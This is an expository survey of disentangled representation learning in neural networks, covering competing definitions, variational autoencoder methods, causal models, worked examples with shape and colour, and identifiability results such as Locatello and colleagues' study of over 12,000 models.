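# Disentangled representations in neural networks: competing definitions and the causal one

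## Representations, factors and causes: the background

A disentangled representation is a neural network's internal description of data that keeps apart the things that vary. Photographs of chairs differ in the shape of the chair, its colour, the lighting and the position of the camera, all of which affect the same pixels. A network with a disentangled representation holds colour in one place and shape in another, so that a person or a program can read or change either one alone. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, illustrate the appeal with a robot that needs an object's shape and position to grasp it, but needs position and colour to point at all the red objects. If the robot's description of the scene keeps these things apart, it can use what each task requires and ignore the rest. Researchers still disagree about the definition, and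 one family of definitions relies on cause and effect.

### Codes and factors

A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input such as an image or a sentence. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe it as a latent numerical summary of the data, "latent" meaning that the numbers do not themselves appear in the data. The function that turns inputs into representations is the encoder. A code is one number in the list, or a fixed group of numbers that belong together. Groups are useful because some quantities do not fit on a single axis. A direction of 359 degrees is almost the same as a direction of 1 degree, so an encoder may do better to store the sine and cosine of the angle, and the pair then counts as one code. (Usage varies, and many papers call the whole list a code.)

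Much of the research uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image into a representation, and a decoder, which turns a representation back into an image. For each image, the encoder outputs a bell curve of plausible values for every code. The computer draws one value from each curve, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values. Training uses no labels and adjusts the encoder and decoder together to improve a score with two terms. One term rewards a close match between the rebuilt image and the original. The other is a penalty that grows as the bell curves move away from a fixed reference distribution, the prior, in which the codes are usually independent and centred on zero. The list of codes is normally far shorter than the list of pixels, so the network has to compress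 the image, and the penalty further limits how much detail the codes carry.

This score does not measure whether shape and colour have separate codes, and a model can rebuild images well without separating them. Suter and colleagues point out that scrambling the codes by any reversible rule and unscrambling them just before the decoder leaves the rebuilt images unchanged. Any separation has to come from something else, such as the penalty term or the choice of data.

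To judge whether codes are separate, one also has to say what they ought to separate. The factors are the underlying quantities whose variation produced the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, illustrate them with a common test set called Shape3D, whose artificial images vary in six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colour of the wall, the colour of the floor, and the viewing angle. A data-generating process, in this case a graphics program, sets the factors and turns them into an observation. The encoder then maps the observation to codes:

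factors → observation → codes

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, describe the same chain from world states to observations to representations, and define disentanglement as a property of the combined map from world states to representations.

The factors at the start of that chain are often unknown. The makers of an artificial test set know them because they chose them, but nobody has a full list of the factors behind street photographs or measurements of gene activity in cells. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) therefore distinguishes the generative process, which is what happened in the world and involves factors, from the generative model, which is the network's learned imitation of that process and uses codes. A model can imitate the process very well without resembling it internally. Moran and Aragam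 note that models with different parameters can produce identical distributions of data even when their internal mechanisms have nothing in common.

### Causes and interventions

The chain has an arrow from factors to observation but leaves open how the factors relate to one another. A structural causal model fills this in. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some noise. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each equation as

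Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is the noise. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := marks a direction, since the right-hand side produces the left and not the other way round. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a graph, which must not contain a loop.

One of their examples is a set of weather stations at different altitudes. Higher stations are colder, so altitude and temperature correlate. The causal model adds a direction that the correlation lacks, because altitude A depends only on noise, while temperature depends on altitude and noise, T := f(A, U). An intervention, written do(.), sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. Moving a station up to 3000 m, do(A = 3000 m), lowers its temperature. Heating a station to 20 °C, do(T = 20 °C), does not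 change its altitude, so P(A | do(T = 20 °C)) = P(A). By contrast, P(A | T = 20 °C), the distribution of altitudes among stations that happen to read 20 °C, is weighted towards low altitudes.

Fixing a variable amounts to deleting the arrows that lead into it on the graph. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its causes without necessarily cutting it off from them. Both kinds can be carried out in real experiments. Moran and Aragam give the example of Perturb-Seq, in which biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable, weaken or activate a chosen gene, and then measure gene activity cell by cell.

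Two variables can also correlate when neither affects the other, because a third variable, called a confounder, affects both. For example, the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe. This could be because storks bring babies, because babies attract storks, or because a confounder such as economic development affects both. Schölkopf and colleagues use this example to show that, without further assumptions, observation can't distinguish the three models, because all of them can produce exactly the same data on storks and births.

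A spurious correlation is a correlation between a variable and a target (what one wants to predict) that does not arise from the variable causing the target. If economic development explains the correlation between storks and births, that correlation is spurious. When the target is rain, its correlation with open umbrellas is also spurious, even though there is no confounder, because rain causes people to open umbrellas. Spurious correlations can support good predictions while conditions stay the same, but they can fail when conditions change. For example, an image classifier that normally recognises an object with high accuracy can perform badly when the object appears in a setting where it seldom appeared during training.

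### The two printers

One small example illustrates all of these notions. It is based on a remark by Suter and colleagues that 3D printers may be able to make certain shapes only in some colours. Suppose a workshop has two 3D printers, A and B, and uses them equally often. Printer A makes a cube with probability 0.9 and otherwise a ball. It prints in red with probability 0.9 and otherwise in blue, independently of the shape. Printer B makes a cube with probability 0.1 and prints in red with probability 0.1, again independently. A camera photographs each object, and the encoder receives only the photograph.

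The factors here are shape and colour. Arrows run from the printer to each factor, and from each factor to the photograph. No arrow joins shape and colour.

Printer A makes a red cube with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and printer B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each printer makes half of the objects, so the overall probability of a red cube is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. A red ball has probability 0.09 on either printer (0.1 × 0.9 on A, 0.9 × 0.1 on B), hence 0.09 overall. The other two cases follow in the same way:

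| | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Ball | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

From the table,

P(red | cube) = 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82

Half of all the objects are red, compared with 82 per cent of the cubes. If shape and colour are each coded as 0 or 1, their correlation is 0.64.

Shape and colour are correlated only because both depend on the printer. Nine in ten cubes come from printer A, which makes mostly red objects, so the chance that a cube is red is again 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Once we know which printer made an object, knowing its shape doesn't help us predict its colour. The printer is therefore a confounder, and forcing an object to be a cube, whichever printer makes it, would leave its chance of being red at 0.5. If colour is the prediction target, its correlation with shape is spurious. The rule "balls are blue" is right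 82 per cent of the time while both printers run, but would be right for only one ball in ten if the workshop scrapped printer B.

Some factors are less independent in their effects than these. Wang and colleagues show a scene in which the position of a lamp and the angle of a swinging pendulum together determine the position and length of the pendulum's shadow. If the shadow's length counts as a factor, then some factors in the scene cause others, unlike in the printer example.

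### Where the word came from

The aim of disentanglement is older than the term. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, took up the idea of a factorial code from Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989). A factorial code is a representation whose parts are statistically independent, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of those parts. One of Schmidhuber's test cases had four input patterns with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. Two on-off units can represent these patterns factorially if each unit is on with probability 1/3. Both units are then on with probability 1/9, each is on alone with probability 2/9, and neither is on with probability 4/9. Schmidhuber's method paired every unit with a small network that learned to predict it from the other units, while the units learned to be unpredictable. The method found a factorial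 code for the four patterns in seven out of ten runs.

Higgins and colleagues trace this use of the term "disentangling" to a 2009 monograph by Yoshua Bengio. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, applied it to faces, where a person's identity can affect the pixels more than their expression does, even when the task is to recognise the expression. A representation that separates the two is useful for recognising either. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made disentangling a general aim and contrasted it with the older aim of invariance, which discards information about the factors a feature ignores. They preferred to keep as much information as possible and separate it by factor, since it is hard to know in advance which parts a later task will need. They also assumed that factors tend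 to change independently of one another, and left open how to express the aim in a form a computer could optimise.

According to Higgins and colleagues, most methods before β-VAE needed to know the factors in advance, and the rest seldom worked beyond toy data. β-VAE, a modified VAE introduced in 2017, changed this by multiplying the penalty term by a number β, usually greater than one, which pulled the codes harder towards the independent prior. Wang and colleagues report that larger values of β improved separation but made reconstruction worse. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, both from 2018, encouraged independence between the codes more directly. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) ranks VAEs among the most widely used models for disentanglement, but disputes the usual belief that they work because of the independent prior. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*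 (2026) describes a VAE that learns from pairs of an action and the resulting observation, in order to tie each action to the quantities it affects.

Meanwhile, "disentangled" had acquired several meanings. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe a quest for "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors of variation", but the same factors need not have all four properties. In the workshop example, shape and colour are meaningful and both are causes of the photograph, but they are not independent. An encoder that stores shape in one code and colour in another will therefore produce codes that correlate just as the factors do. Some researchers would call that encoder disentangled and others would not. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) presents causal requirements as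 stronger than ordinary disentanglement, because a change in one code must then correspond to a change in one underlying cause, with effects that spread as they would in the real process. This leaves open what it means to call a representation disentangled and what the causal version adds.

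## What people mean informally by "disentangled"

Researchers use "disentangled" in at least five informal ways. A single network can satisfy several of them, but people adopted them for different purposes, and a representation that is ideal for one purpose can be useless for another.

### Five meanings and their uses

In machine learning, "disentangled" most commonly means that each factor has its own code. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes a representation in which a change in one factor should change one part. Wang and colleagues call a very similar rule the intuitive definition and report that most methods follow it. It appeals to people who build general-purpose encoders and hope that separate codes will make a network easier to explain and control, and better at handling new data. The size of a code depends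 on the application. For simple artificial images, researchers usually look for one or a few numbers per factor. For photographs of people, they may settle for two long vectors, one for identity and one for pose.

Others mean that a person can name the parts of the representation, which is semantic separation. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, wanted an interpretable model of how the brain responds to faces. They trained a network whose codes had to be statistically independent, and human raters could interpret most of the codes, which covered things like rotation, lighting and hairstyle. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, also include interpretability as part of disentanglement, alongside informativeness and separability. But a code that is easy to name need not match a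 single factor. In the workshop with two printers, a code that switches on only for red cubes is easy to name, but it mixes shape with colour.

People who generate or edit images often want factors they can vary one at a time. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on medical images, calls a factor disentangled when any intervention on it produces a specific change in the generated data. In practice, one takes the representation of a known image, moves it along the direction for, say, orientation, and decodes the result. This tests the decoder as well as the encoder, but it tests only the model, since changing a number inside a network need not correspond to any intervention on a real object.

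A fourth use of the word concerns removal. Suppose a hospital wants software that finds the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, in a scan. The angle of the patient's head is a nuisance, because it changes the image without mattering to the task. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Achille and Soatto (2017) that a good representation should keep everything the task needs and as little else as possible, so that nuisances have no effect on it. Work in this tradition often speaks of "disentangling" the nuisance from the rest, and Higgins and colleagues expressly set that sense aside. Like Bengio and colleagues, they prefer to keep the information, since a later task may need it. (Deciding what counts as a nuisance also raises causal questions.)

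Neuroscientists use "disentangled" in a geometric sense. They treat the activity of a hundred neurons as a point in a space with a hundred axes, one per neuron. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026) call representations disentangled when different variables in the environment move this point in independent or orthogonal (right-angled) directions. These directions can run diagonally between the axes, so no single neuron has to represent a single variable.

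The purpose here is to explain how animals apply what they learned in one situation to another. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, give the example of a triangle or a circle that is either red or blue. Each of the four combinations produces a pattern of neural activity, which can be treated as a point. Suppose the four points form a square, with shape varying along one side and colour along the other. A linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the activities with a threshold, can then learn to distinguish triangles from circles using only red examples and succeed on blue ones. If the points are placed at random, the decoder fails on the blue examples.

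The researchers applied the test to two monkeys that had learned to choose between two targets, where a visual cue signalled whether to repeat their last choice or switch. The monkeys were equally accurate, but while the cue was on the screen, its shape passed the test in one monkey and the rule it signalled passed in the other. The researchers then re-examined the behaviour and found a difference in reaction times that they had missed.

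Even within neuroscience, the vocabulary varies. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, call representations that support such generalisation "abstract" and equate them with what machine learning researchers call disentangled. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, distinguish abstract representations, which encode each factor linearly and in roughly orthogonal directions, from disentangled ones, which must be orthogonal but need not be linear.

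### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

In 2018 two groups independently broke the idea of one code per factor into three properties. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, were dissatisfied that researchers still judged representations mainly by looking at pictures. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, arrived at nearly the same properties under different names:

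| Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and Williams | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Disentanglement | Each code depends on at most one factor |
| Compactness | Completeness | Each factor is carried by only one code |
| Explicitness | Informativeness | The factors can be recovered from the codes |

The names can be confusing for two reasons. First, Eastwood and Williams use "disentanglement" for one of three properties, whereas most people use it for the whole idea. The names in the left-hand column avoid this problem. Second, *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later kept informativeness and added a separate measure called explicitness, meaning how easy a representation is to use.

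The exact definition of modularity matters when factors are correlated. Ridgeway and Mozer require each code to convey information about at most one factor. In the workshop, 82 per cent of cubes are red, so a code that stores only shape also conveys information about colour and would fail, although it ignores colour completely. Ridgeway and Mozer tested their ideas on factors that vary independently, where this problem does not arise. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, avoid it by defining modularity through functions instead of probabilities. Under their definition, the shape code must stay the same when colour changes and shape is held fixed, regardless of how the two are correlated.

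Explicitness has a stricter and a looser version. Let s be shape (1 for a cube, −1 for a ball) and c be colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). Suppose an encoder outputs the two codes c and s × c. Multiplying them gives s, because c × c is always 1, so the codes contain all the information about shape and colour. But no weighted sum of the codes separates cubes from balls. Ridgeway and Mozer would call this encoder less explicit than one that outputs s and c, because recovering the shape takes more computation. Zhang and Sugiyama accept any decoder. Eastwood and Williams point out that their informativeness measure depends on how powerful a decoder is allowed.

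Researchers agree more on some of these properties than on others. According to Higgins and colleagues, every earlier approach accepted modularity, and most people also wanted the representation to capture all the factors, but they did not agree on whether a linear decoder should be enough. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) treats modularity alone as the property that corresponds to disentanglement.

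Compactness is the most disputed property. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition because it would rule out storing an angle as a sine and a cosine, and because a network that must find the shortest possible code has few acceptable solutions, so training may get stuck on a poor one. Eastwood and Williams keep compactness but concede much of the point about angles, noting that a VAE with the usual bell-shaped prior can't accurately capture a circular factor in a single number. Part of the dispute disappears if the sine and cosine together count as one code, as they may under the definition of a code used so far.

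The properties can also conflict during training. Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier penalty term, on pictures of video-game characters that differed in seven factors, such as hair, armour and weapon. As they raised β, modularity improved but explicitness got worse.

### Four encoders for shape and colour

Zhang and Sugiyama use four simple encoders to show that an encoder can have one of these properties without another. In the versions below, the input is a photograph of an object from the workshop, and the encoder outputs two codes, the first meant for shape and the second for colour. A code may be a pair of numbers. The last column shows whether shape can be decoded from the first code alone, and colour from the second alone.

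| Encoder | First code | Second code | Modular | Compact | Explicit | Own code enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rotation | (s − c)/√2 | (s + c)/√2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Full copies | s and c | s and c | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated factor | s and s | c | Yes | Yes, if the pair is one code | Yes | Yes |

The constant encoder outputs zeros whatever the photograph shows. Neither code depends on more than one factor, because neither depends on anything, so the encoder is perfectly modular and also worthless. This is why modularity alone is a trivial requirement. (The encoder fails compactness if each factor must have exactly one code, as the table assumes. If "only one" allows none, it passes that too.)

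The rotation turns the two axes by 45 degrees. A red cube gets the codes 0 and √2, and a blue cube gets √2 and 0, so changing the colour alone changes both codes. The first code is 0 for both a red cube and a blue ball, so it doesn't determine the shape by itself. Both original values can still be recovered, since adding the two codes and dividing by √2 gives s, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives c. A representation can therefore be explicit, even in the strict linear sense, when each code completely mixes shape and colour.

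Codes can also mix factors to different degrees. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) describes a test in which each code is a weighted sum of its own factor, with weight 1 − α, and the next factor, with weight α. With two factors, s and c, and α = 0.25, the codes are 0.75s + 0.25c and 0.25s + 0.75c. Subtracting 0.5 times the second code from 1.5 times the first gives exactly s. The representation is less modular and less compact than at α = 0, but just as explicit.

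In the encoder with full copies, each code contains both factors. Someone who needs only the shape can use the first code alone, but that code also changes whenever the colour does. An encoder can therefore let us read each factor from its own code without being modular.

The encoder with a repeated factor is modular and explicit, and its only oddity is that it stores shape twice. If the two copies count as separate codes, it is no longer compact. The repetition also causes problems when varying things one at a time, because changing only one copy of s produces a code that represents a cube and a ball at once. No photograph produces such a code, and the decoder's output for it could be anything. For people who want to explore the codes freely, Zhang and Sugiyama suggest also requiring that every possible combination of codes correspond to some combination of factors.

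### Why modularity and explicitness work together

Someone who wants separate codes would reject the table's two explicit but non-modular encoders, and anyone would reject the constant encoder, because its codes carry no information. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if an encoder is both modular and explicit, each factor can be decoded from its own code. To prove this for shape and colour, suppose the first code depends only on shape and the second only on colour. If a cube and a ball had the same first code, then a red cube and a red ball would have the same first code and, because both are red, the same second code. No decoder could tell them apart, which contradicts explicitness. So cubes and balls must have different first codes, and a lookup table can turn the first code into the shape. The same argument works for colour.

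Separate codes for shape and colour are useful because a program that needs only the shape can discard the colour code without losing any information about shape, and the shape code won't change when the colour does. Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement, which is also Ridgeway and Mozer's position.

The proof relies on red cubes and red balls both existing. Suppose the workshop made only red cubes and blue balls. An encoder could then output 0 as its first code and c as its second. It would be modular, and also explicit, because the shape can be worked out from the colour. But the first code would contain no information about shape. Zhang and Sugiyama rule this out by assuming that every combination of factor values can occur. This assumption concerns only the support, the set of possible combinations, so it doesn't matter how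 often each one occurs. The two printers satisfy it, since even red balls and blue cubes each make up 9 per cent of the output.

### Should codes line up with single neurons?

The rotation fails modularity, but a neuroscientist might call it disentangled. Its four points form a square standing on one corner. Changing a ball to a cube moves the point in the same direction whether the object is red or blue, and changing blue to red moves it at right angles to that direction. A linear decoder that learned shape from red objects alone would also work on blue ones.

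Vafidis and colleagues argue that a representation should count as disentangled if a linear decoder can recover each factor from it. They trained networks to answer many yes-or-no questions at once about two hidden factors, given noisy inputs. They then fitted a linear decoder on three quarters of the range of factor values and tested it on the remaining quarter. For their recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, the decoder explained a median of 96 per cent of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97 per cent when it was fitted on the whole range. Individual units responded to both factors, so these networks would not count as disentangled under a definition that required each unit to stand for one factor. Vafidis and colleagues see nothing special about single neurons and want both computer science and neuroscience to adopt the broader meaning.

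Higgins and colleagues don't require alignment either. They want each kind of change, such as a change of position or colour, to have its own independent part of the representation, but the axes within and across those parts can point in any suitable direction. By contrast, Eastwood and Williams describe the ideal code as the factors themselves, possibly reordered and rescaled, which rules out a rotation. Ridgeway and Mozer deliberately chose a training method that separates classes along particular axes.

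In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared the codes of a β-VAE with neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to faces, and found a strong match between single codes, for things such as age or gender, and single neurons. This shows that a brain can align factors with single neurons, at least for faces. It does not show that a representation without such alignment is entangled, and the networks of Vafidis and colleagues do not show that alignment is useless.

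How much alignment matters depends on who will use the representation. A linear decoder trained on examples with known shapes and colours handles a rotated representation as easily as an aligned one. A person inspecting the units one by one without such examples does not know which directions to look in, and sometimes the data can't reveal them. If two factors follow independent bell curves of the same width, rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the data also depend on them linearly, no method can recover the original axes from the data alone. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that in such cases informativeness still makes sense, but their other two properties depend on an arbitrary choice of rotation. One could use the true factor values to find the best rotation, but they want to evaluate models that will have to work without those values.

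## Disentanglement as statistical independence

From 2017 to 2019 the most influential methods aimed at something easier to measure than modularity. They shared Schmidhuber's aim of making the codes statistically independent, so that the distribution of the codes z₁ to zₙ over the whole data set, q(z), factorises:

q(z) = q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(zₙ)

Statistical independence is a practical criterion because it can be tested with only an encoder and enough images, whereas checking modularity requires knowing the factors. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, assume that the factors vary independently and want each code to match one factor. From this it follows that the codes should vary independently too. But the methods rely on the converse, that independent codes have separated the factors, which does not follow.

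### The β-VAE penalty and its successors

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, began with a constrained problem: rebuild the images as well as possible while keeping the encoder's bell curves within a fixed distance of the prior. Replacing the limit with a penalty gives the score that training maximises, averaged over all images x:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

q(z | x) stands for the bell curves that the encoder outputs for image x, and E for an average over codes drawn from them. The first term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, which is high when the codes allow a faithful reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Under the prior p(z), the codes are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a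 bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE.

A network whose codes can carry little information has to describe the images compactly, and Higgins, Matthey and colleagues hypothesised that the compact description would give each independent factor its own code. They had no formula for choosing β, and their demonstrations used 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for 3D faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They suggested finding a good value either with a score that requires some labels or by inspecting the output.

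The penalty combines several effects, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed by splitting its average over the data set into three parts:

average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

- I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and codes, meaning how much the codes reveal about which image the encoder received.
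- KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) is the total correlation. It compares the real distribution of the codes with the one they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are.
- The final sum measures how far each code, taken alone, strays from its prior.

Raising β makes all three more costly. That explains why β-VAE rebuilds images less well as β grows, since part of the penalty falls on the very information that reconstruction needs. Kim and Mnih argued that the extra pressure on mutual information may be unnecessary for disentangling, and Chen and colleagues credited β-VAE's success to the total correlation. Both groups therefore left the ordinary VAE score alone and added a penalty on total correlation only:

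E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

This is the objective of FactorVAE, and β-TCVAE has the same one with γ = β − 1. The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each training image. FactorVAE shuffles each code separately across a batch of images, which breaks any link between codes but keeps the distribution of each one. A second network then learns to distinguish real lists of codes from shuffled ones, and the better it can do so, the more dependent the codes are. β-TCVAE estimates the total correlation with a weighted formula on each batch, without a second network.

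Both methods improved on β-VAE in their inventors' tests. Kim and Mnih obtained higher disentanglement scores for the same quality of reconstruction. On pictures of chairs, Chen and colleagues found codes for the chair's material and for the rotation of swivel legs, which β-VAE had missed. They also trained β-TCVAE from 40 random starting points at each of several values of β, and found that a lower average total correlation was associated with a higher average disentanglement score.

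Low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. Kim and Mnih give the example of an encoder that outputs the prior whatever the image shows, which has zero total correlation but carries no information about the image. The reconstruction term rules out this encoder, but not informative codes whose dimensions are independent and yet each mix many factors of variation.

### A rotation that leaves the codes independent

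Suppose a program draws balls that vary in size and brightness. Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the brightness, each measured from its average in standard deviations, and suppose that they are independent and standard normal. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new code has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Rotated normal variables are still jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so y₁ and y₂ are also independent and standard normal. The same result follows from the joint density, which depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, which rotation does not change.

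The rotated codes also match the prior as closely as the original ones, and they fit the data equally well because the decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the ball. But each rotated code mixes size with brightness. A ball of average brightness whose size is one standard deviation above average has z = (1, 0) and y = (0.71, 0.71). If its size grows to two standard deviations above average, both rotated codes rise to 1.41.

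In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues noted that independent codes are not necessarily disentangled, and they built their score to check for more than independence. A real VAE also favours some rotations over others, because its encoder usually describes the uncertainty of each code separately. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 result by Rolinek and colleagues that this design favours codes whose directions are locally at right angles. This effect comes from the encoder's design rather than from the independence of the codes.

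### What the data can and cannot identify

A representation is identifiable when the data and the assumptions together fix it uniquely, up to stated harmless changes such as reordering the codes. Statisticians studied this question long before VAEs, under the name of independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear, the rotation problem arises only when the sources are normally distributed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes how sources with other distributions make the linear model identifiable. For example, if two independent sources are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, plotting them against each other fills a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When one coordinate of a point in the diamond takes its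 largest value, the other must be zero, so the rotated codes are no longer independent. The codes are independent only along the original axes, or the same axes reordered or flipped.

Cameras do not mix factors linearly, and in 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that independence is not enough to recover the factors when the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes their construction, which takes any two random variables x₁ and x₂ and builds a quantity g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. For example, let x₁ be a person's height, x₂ their foot length, and g the percentile of their foot length among people of the same height. At every height, a tenth of people fall in the lowest tenth, so g is independent of height even though foot length is not. Height and g together determine foot length, so no information is lost. But one could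 equally start from foot length and compute the percentile of height, and independence alone gives no reason to prefer either pair.

The proof assumes that each observation is drawn independently from the same distribution. Hyvärinen's annotated list of papers, *Publications*, describes the solutions as highly non-unique when the data have no temporal structure. It also notes that the 1999 paper found an identifiable version by strongly restricting the nonlinear function.

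Locatello and colleagues brought the argument to disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem concerns two or more factors that vary continuously and independently, so that their joint density is a product, p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ). It states that infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the support of z onto itself, have both of these properties:

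- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every component of f(z) changes when any single component of z changes.

The proof uses the same rotation. It converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentile to a standard normal value, rotates the result so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, and then reverses the two conversions. Suppose the size and brightness of the balls are independent but follow other continuous distributions. A ball at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness becomes (1, 0) in normal values, then (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and ends up at the 76th percentile on both new factors. If the sources are spread evenly over a square, a plain rotation would be detectable from the shape, but this mixing is not, because the conversion to normal values first turns the square into a bell-shaped cloud.

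Suppose that some method finds an encoder perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second data-generating process, with factors f(z), would produce the same distribution of images, but the encoder would be completely entangled with respect to f(z). A learner cannot tell the two processes apart if it has only unlabelled images and makes no assumption about how the factors produce them. This result does not cover correlated factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect that it could extend to them.

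They leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real processes may have structure that a method can exploit if it has an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, for example, assumes that small changes in different factors always alter the observation in perpendicular directions, and that at most one factor is normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the data identify the factors up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. If two factors are normal, the data still cannot rule out a rotation that mixes them. Other researchers add data, such as the order of frames in a video, instead of restricting the process.

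### The study of 12,000 models

The theorem leaves open whether popular methods have suitable biases. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven data sets of simple images with known factors. They used six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each combination of method, data set and strength. A seed sets the random choices made during training, such as the network's starting weights. In total they trained 12,600 models (6 × 7 × 6 × 50), all with the same network architecture and ten codes, and computed six disentanglement scores for each.

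The penalties did not even make the numbers that people use independent of one another. Training applies the penalty to values drawn at random from the encoder's bell curves, but users normally take the centre of each curve as the code. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the drawn values but raised that of the centres. The one exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the centres.

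The random seed mattered more than the choice of method. On average, the method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, which leaves 41 per cent to the seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. Chen and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in their tests, where about half of the β-TCVAE runs scored well and the others could still do poorly. A strong relation between average total correlation and average score is therefore of limited help in choosing one trained network.

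Choosing good models without labels proved very hard. Neither reconstruction error nor total correlation reliably identified the better ones. Locatello and colleagues also tried selecting a method and penalty strength on one data set and reusing them elsewhere. When only the seed changed, the selected settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the score also changed. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the experiments to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions.

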